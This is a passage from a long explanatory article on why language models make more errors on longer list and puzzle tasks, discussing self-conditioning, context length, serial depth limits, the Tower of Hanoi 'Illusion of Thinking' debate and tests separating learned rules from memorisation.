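Accuracy was most sensitive to changes in the test questions when models were given chain-of-thought prompts. On average, it fell about three times as steeply with these prompts as with most others, although the effect varied widely between tasks and models. This seems to conflict with the coin-flip results, where written steps helped models on longer questions.

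Part of the difference may come from how de Wynter ran the tests. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. A model that worked through a 567-character string symbol by symbol could have run out of tokens before answering. In the parity task, the shift changed only the pattern of 0s and 1s, and the strings averaged 17 or 18 digits throughout, so a score averaged over all nine tasks doesn't measure the effect of longer questions alone.

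### What nobody seems to have tested

De Wynter left out reasoning models because a user cannot control the steps they write, and expects them to do better but still lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. No tests from 2025 or 2026 appear to vary the length of the examples for a reasoning model on letter concatenation or reversal. Examples may matter less for these models, since they write out steps without being shown how. This is a guess based on one older model, GPT-4-Turbo, which did as well on last-letter concatenation without examples as with them.

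Nobody seems to have published letter-concatenation scores for prompts with long examples, whether the questions are long or short. The published tests use short examples, so examples and questions match in length only when the questions are also short, as in the two-word tests by Wei and colleagues.

The gap is similar for reversal, where Qian and colleagues also paired short examples with longer questions. In de Wynter's study, models had to answer yes or no for the longer strings, which is a different task from writing out the reversed list.

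The most useful missing test would pair 12-word examples with 12-word questions. If those examples restored most of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 lost between four words and twelve, the unfamiliar length would have largely caused the decline. If they made no difference, the cause would have been the extra work in a longer list.

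## Why do errors become more likely as the list grows?

Longer lists can produce more errors for three reasons. The model has more chances to make a mistake, even if its error rate per item stays the same. Its context, the text it reads before each step, also gets longer, which may make every item harder to handle. Finally, its own mistakes become part of that context and may lead it to make more, an effect called self-conditioning.

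If a model handles each item correctly with a fixed probability p, its accuracy on a list of n items is pⁿ, so a fixed error rate can't explain steeper declines. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, doesn't affect exact-match accuracy on a single list, because the first error already makes the answer wrong. It does matter in long conversations and in any test that scores each step.

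### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the right answers are 88, 57 and −7.

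Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did this task without writing any steps. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which is high for a model with near-perfect first turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversations went on. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

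The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. The models looked up single numbers almost perfectly over many turns, and were just as good at adding two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the running sum, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to do the lookups. The main difficulty was therefore keeping the sum up to date. The joining errors in letter concatenation follow a similar pattern.

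### Planting errors in the conversation

Models often do worse after a mistake, but this alone doesn't show that the mistake is the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain the difference, because they make both the first failure and later ones more likely.

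Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly added the new number to the previous sum, even when that sum was wrong. For example, if the previous answer was 60 instead of 57 and the next number was −64, the right answer was −4.

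Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that the longer context contributes to errors. This drop shrank as models got larger. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three open models with more than 200 billion parameters each, were almost perfect at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, including in the three very large models. The number of turns was the same, so the extra drop must have come from the errors. Larger models were thus less affected by the length of a conversation, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate.

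Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning arises because language models learn to predict likely continuations, and a conversation full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related effect in six small models that issue commands to software tools. After a command failed, the models wrote exactly the same command in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, and the error message made little difference.

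With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. Or they may have been less exposed to it, because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Gemma3 models with a plain chain of thought were still less accurate after earlier errors, although they were reading artificial reasoning that the researchers had inserted.

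Removing old turns from the conversation also helped. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but it would not work for a task that depends on earlier items. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating each step of long puzzles did more to make models reliable than shortening the context. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

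### How much does length matter on its own?

A longer context can lower accuracy even when it contains no errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler.

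The effect depends on the task and the model. GPT-4o and a Gemini model could add three numbers from a list of 50 without error after 30,000 blank spaces. The letter-concatenation prompts of 2022 were also far shorter than Du and colleagues' inputs, so length alone is unlikely to explain why accuracy falls between four and twelve words. The content of the extra text probably matters more. A longer list adds items of the same kind, which the model can confuse with the one it needs, much as repeated text can mislead a model that copies by matching nearby text.

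*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured the effects of length and earlier errors on a task closer to list copying. The model reads a string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner, swapping A with T and C with G. Although the rule is simple, on average only 37.8% of the letters in the answers of more than 50 models were correct. This is partly because position-by-position scoring penalises dropped letters heavily.

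The researchers then edited the models' partial answers, either correcting wrong letters or corrupting right ones, and had the models write the next letter again. Corrupting earlier letters lowered accuracy on the next letter more than correcting them raised it. Longer answers also lowered accuracy, but 95% of this effect had appeared by about the 67th letter. The evidence on length is weaker because the researchers estimated its effect statistically rather than varying length directly.

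Corrupted letters might make a model lose its place, but that can't fully explain the harm they do. If the model finds the next letter by matching its last few against the input, the most recent letters should matter most. However, the share of correct letters in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten.

A single mistake can also make later answers wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 records, given one at a time. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code, increase a counter by one and report any code it had already seen. The counter was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then changed one of the model's answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value, so every later total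 was wrong even though the model added one correctly each time. When Serval gave the correct count before each record, the model returned to it within two steps.

In this test, when a block of irrelevant text came before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but the error rates for adding numbers and copying codes showed no clear change. Of these three tasks, only counting required the model to carry a value over from its previous answer.

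Errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to about 1.1% in the second. In the second half, the model still missed no more of the repeats that were 5 or 40 steps apart. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which occurred only late in the run, and from new codes that the model reported as repeats. Reversing a longer list likewise requires the model to retrieve items from further back.

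### What written steps add

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and asked for a single final sum. They searched for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. The other reasoning models scored as follows:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
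|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials for each of the largest models. The 80% threshold also gives lower step counts than the 50% threshold normally used for transition points. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

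The order of the computation matters as well as the amount. In a separate test with two words per turn, the researchers had Gemma3-12B write many short answers and took the most common one, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would. This barely improved the model's accuracy, which remained well below its accuracy with a chain of thought.

Errors become more likely as the list grows because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one below. While the model is producing one token, it can't send a result from the last layer back to the first. It has to write the result down as a token, which it can then feed into the first layer when it produces the next one. If each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, a long enough calculation will need more steps than the layers can perform, unless the model writes some of them out.

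Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B and an input of T tokens, their upper bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

Doubling the input adds only 20 operations to a chain of more than 11,000, so a longer question barely increases the depth of the model's computation. Each token the model writes, however, lets it start again at the first layer. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a similar measure of depth has grown only slowly across open models in recent years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes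 most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

Theorists describe the same limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if some of its units can check whether most of their inputs are 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T operations can solve. Such results show what is possible in principle, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that they don't show that a model will learn to use its steps well.

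The theoretical limit doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-V3's failure on the running sum. Numbers can be added in any order, so a transformer could in theory add a whole list in a fixed number of layers, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested multiplying 2×2 grids of numbers, where order matters and a long chain probably can't be computed in a fixed number of layers. Without written steps, none of the models could multiply even two grids. Two grids are too short a chain for the theoretical limit to apply, so this failure reflects what the models had learned to do in one pass.

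Letter concatenation and reversal depend even less on long chains, because each letter or word in the answer comes from one place in the list. The model also makes a new pass through its layers for every token it writes, so a longer list brings more passes along with more work. Finding a word and extracting its last letter in one pass is hard, so the fixed number of layers can explain why it helps to write out each letter before joining them. But it doesn't explain why a model that writes out its steps still does worse on twelve words than on four.

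### Wrong answers inside small models

To find the cause inside the models, Li and colleagues first checked whether errors were spread evenly across the solution, and found that one or two types usually dominated. In the 50-step parity task, a coin-flip question, the model writes each person's name in turn and whether that person flips the coin. Writing the wrong name, such as "Alexander" instead of "Matthew", accounted for 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. In the three tasks they plotted against length, the dominant types became much more common as steps were added, while the other errors changed little.

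The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, of which Qwen2.5-7B has 784. They tested a head by setting its output to zero and measuring how the probability of the next token changed. If the probability of a wrong name fell, that head had been contributing to the mistake.

Some heads in the later layers added the answer to the model's running calculation. When the researchers translated the output of two of these heads into words, both the wrong name and the right one were near the top of the list, so the information needed for the right answer was still present when the model made the mistake. Other heads, mostly in earlier layers, pushed the model toward the wrong name. Switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure comes from only ten wrong predictions, but the effect also appeared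 in 100 new ones. Of 300 predictions that had been right, most stayed right.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that longer problems intensify this competition because the model has more names to search through and relies more on attention heads that follow local patterns. Comparing right predictions with wrong ones doesn't test this hypothesis.

The researchers built a system that corrects mistakes as they happen, acting when the model is uncertain about the next token. A small separate model chooses three heads from a short list, the system switches each off in turn, and the most common result becomes the next token. Across seven tasks, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 41.7% to 48.5%. Accuracy reached 61.3% when an oracle, a program with access to the right answers, identified where each error occurred, so much of the remaining difficulty was in detecting the errors.

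The gains were smaller in letter concatenation with six words:

| Model | Unchanged | Automatic correction | Errors located by an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 81.0% | 82.3% | 90.7% |

With so few lists, the smallest gains could be due to chance. The method also has a weakness with Qwen3-8B, whose measured uncertainty averaged 0.000 whether it joined the letters correctly or not. A system that acts only when uncertainty is high would miss most of these mistakes, and such complete confidence is hard to reconcile with a close competition between two answers.

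The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and automatic correction raised its average accuracy from 60.1% to 64.5%. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained four points on three tasks. Whether similar heads cause errors in GPT-5 or Claude is unknown, because outside researchers can't switch off parts of models whose parameters are private. Those models' scores on the running sum don't settle the question either, because a wrong total doesn't show which step failed. Testing closed models for self-conditioning would be easier, since it only requires changing earlier answers in a conversation. However, Sinha and colleagues ran their planted-error experiment only on open models.

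## Does a transition point mark a limit of reasoning?

If a model joins the last letters of four words correctly but fails with twelve, the longer list contained no new rule and no harder words. Some researchers conclude from failures like this that the model was not really reasoning on the short lists either. The argument has four premises:

1. The model knows the rule, because it gets short lists right.
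2. A longer list changes only the length of the question.
3. A solver that reasons from a rule would keep applying it, however long the list.
4. Past the transition point, the model stops applying the rule.

If all four are true, the model must have been doing something other than reasoning on the short lists, such as imitating similar questions from its training. A milder conclusion is that the model reasons, but only for a limited number of steps. The best-known evidence for either conclusion comes from puzzles, which researchers can lengthen much like lists.

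### Four growing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the last puzzle, a form of Blocks World, the model merges two stacks of blocks into one.

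The Apple researchers collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

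The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed. The models were mostly well below their output limits, so they could have written more. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In another test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same sizes. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes and agrees with Mirzadeh's statement that this result, along with what the models wrote while reasoning, shows that their process is "not logical and intelligent".

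However, the supplied algorithms were not easy to follow by hand. The checker-jumping algorithm tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still has to search for a solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive. To move eight disks, it first moves seven, which means first moving six, and so on, and the model has to remember all the unfinished stages. In a simpler method, the player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A prompt with that method would better test whether models can follow simple steps.

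### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely discussed reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek, Ge and colleagues note in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) that the reply began as a joke, but they consider some of its objections legitimate.

One objection is that long solutions don't fit in the output, but this can't explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at eight or nine disks. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped their results above 12 disks. An eight-disk solution, however, needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

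Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early even though they could have continued. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave an unfinished list of legal moves. But a tendency toward brevity could also cause illegal moves if it led the model to stop tracking where the disks were.

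Lawsen's other main objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the study counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong by about the fourth crossing in the river puzzle. This early failure is weak evidence about the effect of length. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. If so, the models had never learned to solve such puzzles reliably, and the argument's first premise is false.

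### Does success on short lists show that a model knows the rule?

On short lists, a method that works only for short lists gives the same answers as the real rule. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example, using small models trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "GATE" becomes "TNGR". Another moves the first letter to the end, so "GATE" becomes "ATEG". The models learned to write out the result of each operation in turn.

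Models trained only on four-letter strings handled new four-letter strings very well but failed on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters to make their output four letters long. They had evidently learned something closer to writing four letters than to performing the operation on every letter.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how badly a model can do on unfamiliar questions. Let B be the largest possible loss, which is a measure of error, and let Δ measure how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Then, with high probability,

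test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The theorem fits the experiments but doesn't explain them. If every training string has four letters and every test string has five, Δ is 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the loss is about 2B, which adds no information because the loss can never exceed B. The theorem is therefore equally consistent with a model succeeding or failing at a new length.

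The experiments apply only partly to large commercial models. The small models saw strings of only one length in training, so "write four letters" fitted the data as well as the real rule did. A commercial model has seen lists of many lengths, and GPT-4-Turbo handled coin-flip questions about ten times longer than its examples. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but fine-tuning on a single length may itself teach a model to expect that length. They acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data, because that data is secret.

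In a related experiment, models trained on some combinations of the operations failed on a new combination. They learned it quickly once a very small share of examples of it, about 0.015%, was added to the training data. Such a failure can therefore reflect a gap in the training data that is easy to fill.

Large models can also fail to use a rule they can apply. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one slightly to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and they can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models did well on the hard originals but often failed on the easy versions, where they reused steps from the original solution. Every model did better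 when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans.

These puzzles are better evidence of imitation than a transition point is. The easy versions are no longer than the originals and need fewer steps, so accumulated small errors can't explain the failures.

### Does only the length change?

The size of a puzzle can be a misleading measure of its length. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a solver makes every move correctly 99.8% of the time, however large the puzzle:

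| Disks | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2% |

On a chart with disks along the bottom, this looks like a collapse, although the solver never gets any worse at making a move.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They hypothesized that accuracy should fall gradually if models reason and abruptly if they rely on rough patterns. But when they describe the Tower of Hanoi, they give the constant-error formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. They overlook this when they interpret their results, since an abrupt drop as disks are added can't distinguish between the two explanations.

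A constant error rate per move does not fully explain the Apple study's results. By Marcus's reading of its charts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. Even if the seven-disk score was only 60%, a constant error rate would give about 36% with eight disks. Claude's early moves were also less reliable in the larger puzzle. It often made all 127 moves of a seven-disk solution correctly, but with eight disks it usually made a mistake by about the fiftieth move.

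Accuracy may drop sharply because the models change method. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles they skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. If this causes the drop, the transition point marks the size at which a model stops working through the puzzle, which may be smaller than the largest puzzle it could solve by working carefully.

Malek and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty of each step constant by making simple tasks more tedious. In one, the model counts how often each word on a short list appears in a paragraph. These are the scores for counting six words at once:

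| Model | Paragraph length 50–150 | Paragraph length 150–400 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50% | 0% |

OpenAI's o1 did well here, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of length 2,000 or more. Malek and colleagues conclude that reasoning models break down on long simple tasks much as older models did. They suggest causes including errors that accumulate over many steps, trouble finding the relevant words in a long text, and guessing.

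The scoring makes DeepSeek-R1's fall from 95% to 35% look too steep for a constant error rate. The model had five attempts at each of 20 questions, and a question counted as correct if any attempt was right. If every question was equally hard, a score of 95% means that about 45% of single attempts were right. Tripling the list length at a constant error rate would reduce that to about 9%, or a score of roughly 38% with five attempts. The other models with a large drop fell no faster than the same calculation predicts. This is a rough check because there were only 20 questions, but small errors that accumulate could explain these results without any limit on reasoning.

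### Does the model stop applying the rule?

A transition point apparently does mark a limit of reasoning in some tasks. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues asked models whether a given grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, could produce a particular string. If the rules turn S into A followed by B, A into x, and B into y, then S can produce "x y" but not "y x". The tests used 200 randomly generated grammars, many with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

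The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the drop in accuracy occurred as strings grew from about 5 to 15 symbols. The number of steps in the standard method for solving these problems grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times as many steps. But the models' token use peaked at around a tenth of the token limit, on strings of about 4 to 12 symbols, and then declined.

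Six of the eight models showed their written steps. For three of these, all from the GPT-4.1 family, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each answer by whether the model had worked through the rules or guessed from features such as the string's length. The three models guessed more often on longer strings, and the shift came at about the same length as the drop in token use. Since o3 and o4-mini hide their reasoning, the researchers could only infer from token counts that these models also began to guess. They call this "quiet quitting". The tests of OpenAI's models date from April and May 2025, although the paper appeared in a journal in July 2026.

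RELIC is good evidence that a model can abandon a rule when a question gets long, but weaker evidence that the model could not have kept following it. A model that stops at a tenth of its token limit may have been unable to continue, or its training may have favoured short answers. Petty and colleagues believe that the best models could solve some of these problems with a better strategy, but they did not test this. An experiment that made the models complete the full procedure on long strings would show how much of the failure comes from abandoning the procedure.

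The known failures in letter concatenation look different from those in RELIC. They were mostly errors in joining letters that the model had already found, so the model was still applying the rule. Each extra word also adds only one lookup, so a longer list gives a model much less reason to use a shortcut than a longer string does in RELIC.

### Would a reasoner have kept going?

People understand how to repeat a list, but their accuracy still falls as the list gets longer. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 50 people saw digits one at a time and then typed them from memory. The longest sequence they could repeat averaged 6.88 digits, while every language model tested was perfect up to 20. Only 55% of the wrong human answers had the right number of digits, and the rest were too short or too long. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time, probably in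 part because a missing digit shifts all the later ones.

Nobody would conclude from this that people don't understand what it means to repeat a list. But the people were working from memory, so a fairer comparison would count the mistakes people make when they copy or reverse long written lists.

Marcus acknowledges that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and calls this a weakness in the Apple study's argument. But he says people fail because their memory is limited, whereas a language model has gigabytes of it. He also thinks artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so the fact that people make mistakes doesn't excuse its failures.

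The argument about memory is mistaken because storing a list is different from retrieving items from it. The whole list is in the model's input, but the model still has to find the right item at each step, and models make many of their mistakes in doing so. Marcus's point about reliability is sound, but it concerns what people should expect from a machine. Being more reliable than a mathematician doesn't make a calculator better at reasoning.

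A reasoner can make errors on long lists, but a careful one should notice that the task is long, slow down, write more and check the result. By that standard, the fall in token use near the collapse is more troubling than the fall in accuracy. But people also give up on tedious tasks they know how to do.

### Failures of execution

The main alternative explanation is that the models have learned the rule but can't apply it reliably over many steps. The running-sum experiment fits this explanation, because the models could look up and add single numbers almost perfectly but still made errors in the running total.

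The supplied-algorithm test also fits this explanation. Giving the models a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, so finding one was probably not their main difficulty, at least on that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues similarly conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps consistently, but the researchers count this as a failure of reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from the starting position to the goal. By that definition, one illegal move in a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution is a failure of reasoning, and a short program that solves the puzzle reasons perfectly. If reasoning instead means working out what to do, the program does none, while a model that finds the right method but carries out move 50 incorrectly has done most of it.

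Researchers can partly separate the two abilities by asking the model for a program. In the programming language Python, with the list stored under the name `words`, letter concatenation takes one line:

`"".join(w[-1] for w in words)`

List reversal is shorter still:

`words[::-1]`

Neither line changes with the length of the list. A model that writes the correct line has expressed a rule that works for any length, and the computer carries out the steps. If the same model fails on long lists without running code, it has failed to carry out a rule that it can write. If it solves short lists but can't write a correct program, it may never have learned the general rule.

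Lawsen asked models to write a Lua function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens each, but gives no exact scores and ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

A correct program does not prove that the model understands the rule. As Marcus points out, solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web. So are the two lines of Python above, and a model could write any of these from memory. A better test would use an unfamiliar rule, such as taking the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on. Even then, a model that can write the program may not use the same procedure when it works through a list without code.

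Shojaee and colleagues reject the objection that models could solve their puzzles by writing programs. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students solve integrals by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. They also doubt that a model could use tools well on harder problems if it can't follow a sequence of steps by itself. The exam comparison works less well for long lists, because a teacher can test understanding with a few varied integrals and would learn little more from a thousand similar ones except how often the student makes careless mistakes.

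A program solves most of the problem for someone who only needs the right answer. The model can still miscopy a long list when typing it into the program, so the transition point moves to the length at which that happens. A program that reads the list from a file avoids this too.

### Is there a general ceiling?

Models fail after very different numbers of steps in different tasks, which suggests that transition points do not reflect a single limit on reasoning. In the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, models solved more than half of some Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed at river-crossing and checker puzzles that needed about ten to twenty-five. The researchers warn against comparing sizes across puzzles, because a puzzle's difficulty for a model may depend more on the model's training data than on the number of steps.

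The newer models that Utsho and colleagues tested differ in the same way. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi without collapsing. GPT-5 Pro failed there but was the strongest on logic problems that involve satisfying many conditions at once. These results are hard to compare with the Apple study's because they use difficulty levels instead of numbers of disks. Utsho and colleagues also count an answer as a "collapse" if it ran out of room or the checking program couldn't read it.

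AI systems also proved major open theorems in 2026. Such proofs are long arguments in which later steps rely on earlier ones, so a transition point at a few dozen words or a few hundred moves can't be a general limit on these systems' reasoning. But proving a theorem doesn't show that a system can write out a long list without error. Whoever is working on a proof can make many attempts and fix faulty steps before anyone sees the result, while a list task with exact-match scoring usually allows one attempt and no mistakes. Leading models miscopied a few hundred repetitive numbers in June 2026, and a system that makes such errors could still prove a theorem.

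## How can one tell a learned procedure from remembered answers?

A model that gets short lists right may be applying a rule or relying on memory. Accuracy alone can't show which, partly because "memorisation" can mean several things.

### What a model might be remembering

Question recall means reproducing the answer to a question that was in the training data.

Pattern recall means handling the common versions of a task without a method that covers the rare ones. A clear example is decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no more complex than a shift of 13, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, where people use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of those three shifts and fewer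 than 3% with any other.

Probability bias is a model's tendency to produce text that resembles its training data, even when only one answer is right. The model that listed n, e, s and n and then wrote "ness" may have shown this bias. But in another failure that Zhou and colleagues report, the model wrote "yde" where the right answer ended in "dye", so their few examples don't show a consistent tendency towards English words.

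Random lists rule out only that a model remembers the answer to the exact question. Zhou and colleagues used common words, and taking the last letter of a word may be a familiar exercise, so a model might still remember the last letters of individual words. Some last letters are also much more common than others. In their ten sample lists, e, s, t, y and d account for 45 of the 60 last letters, so a model that has lost a letter can guess it correctly far more often than one time in 26.

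### Sentences and shuffled words

McCoy and colleagues tested probability bias on list reversal, among other tasks. The model received a sentence with its words in reverse order and had to restore the original order. The sentences came in three versions:

- probable: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- less probable: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- improbable: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

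The probable sentences came from a news service. The researchers used another language model to swap in unlikely words, then shuffled the result, leaving the first and last words in place.

GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. Both kinds of answer had the same number of words, so length can't explain the gap. A procedure that only moves words by position should work equally well on both. In one failure, the right answer began "True, not was totally he pleased" and GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased", which is slightly closer to normal English.

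Improbable answers may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 scored 86% when reversing ordinary sentences, even though the reversed sentences are also very improbable. Shuffled sentences may be especially difficult because a small change often makes them more natural.

The researchers explain the bias with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

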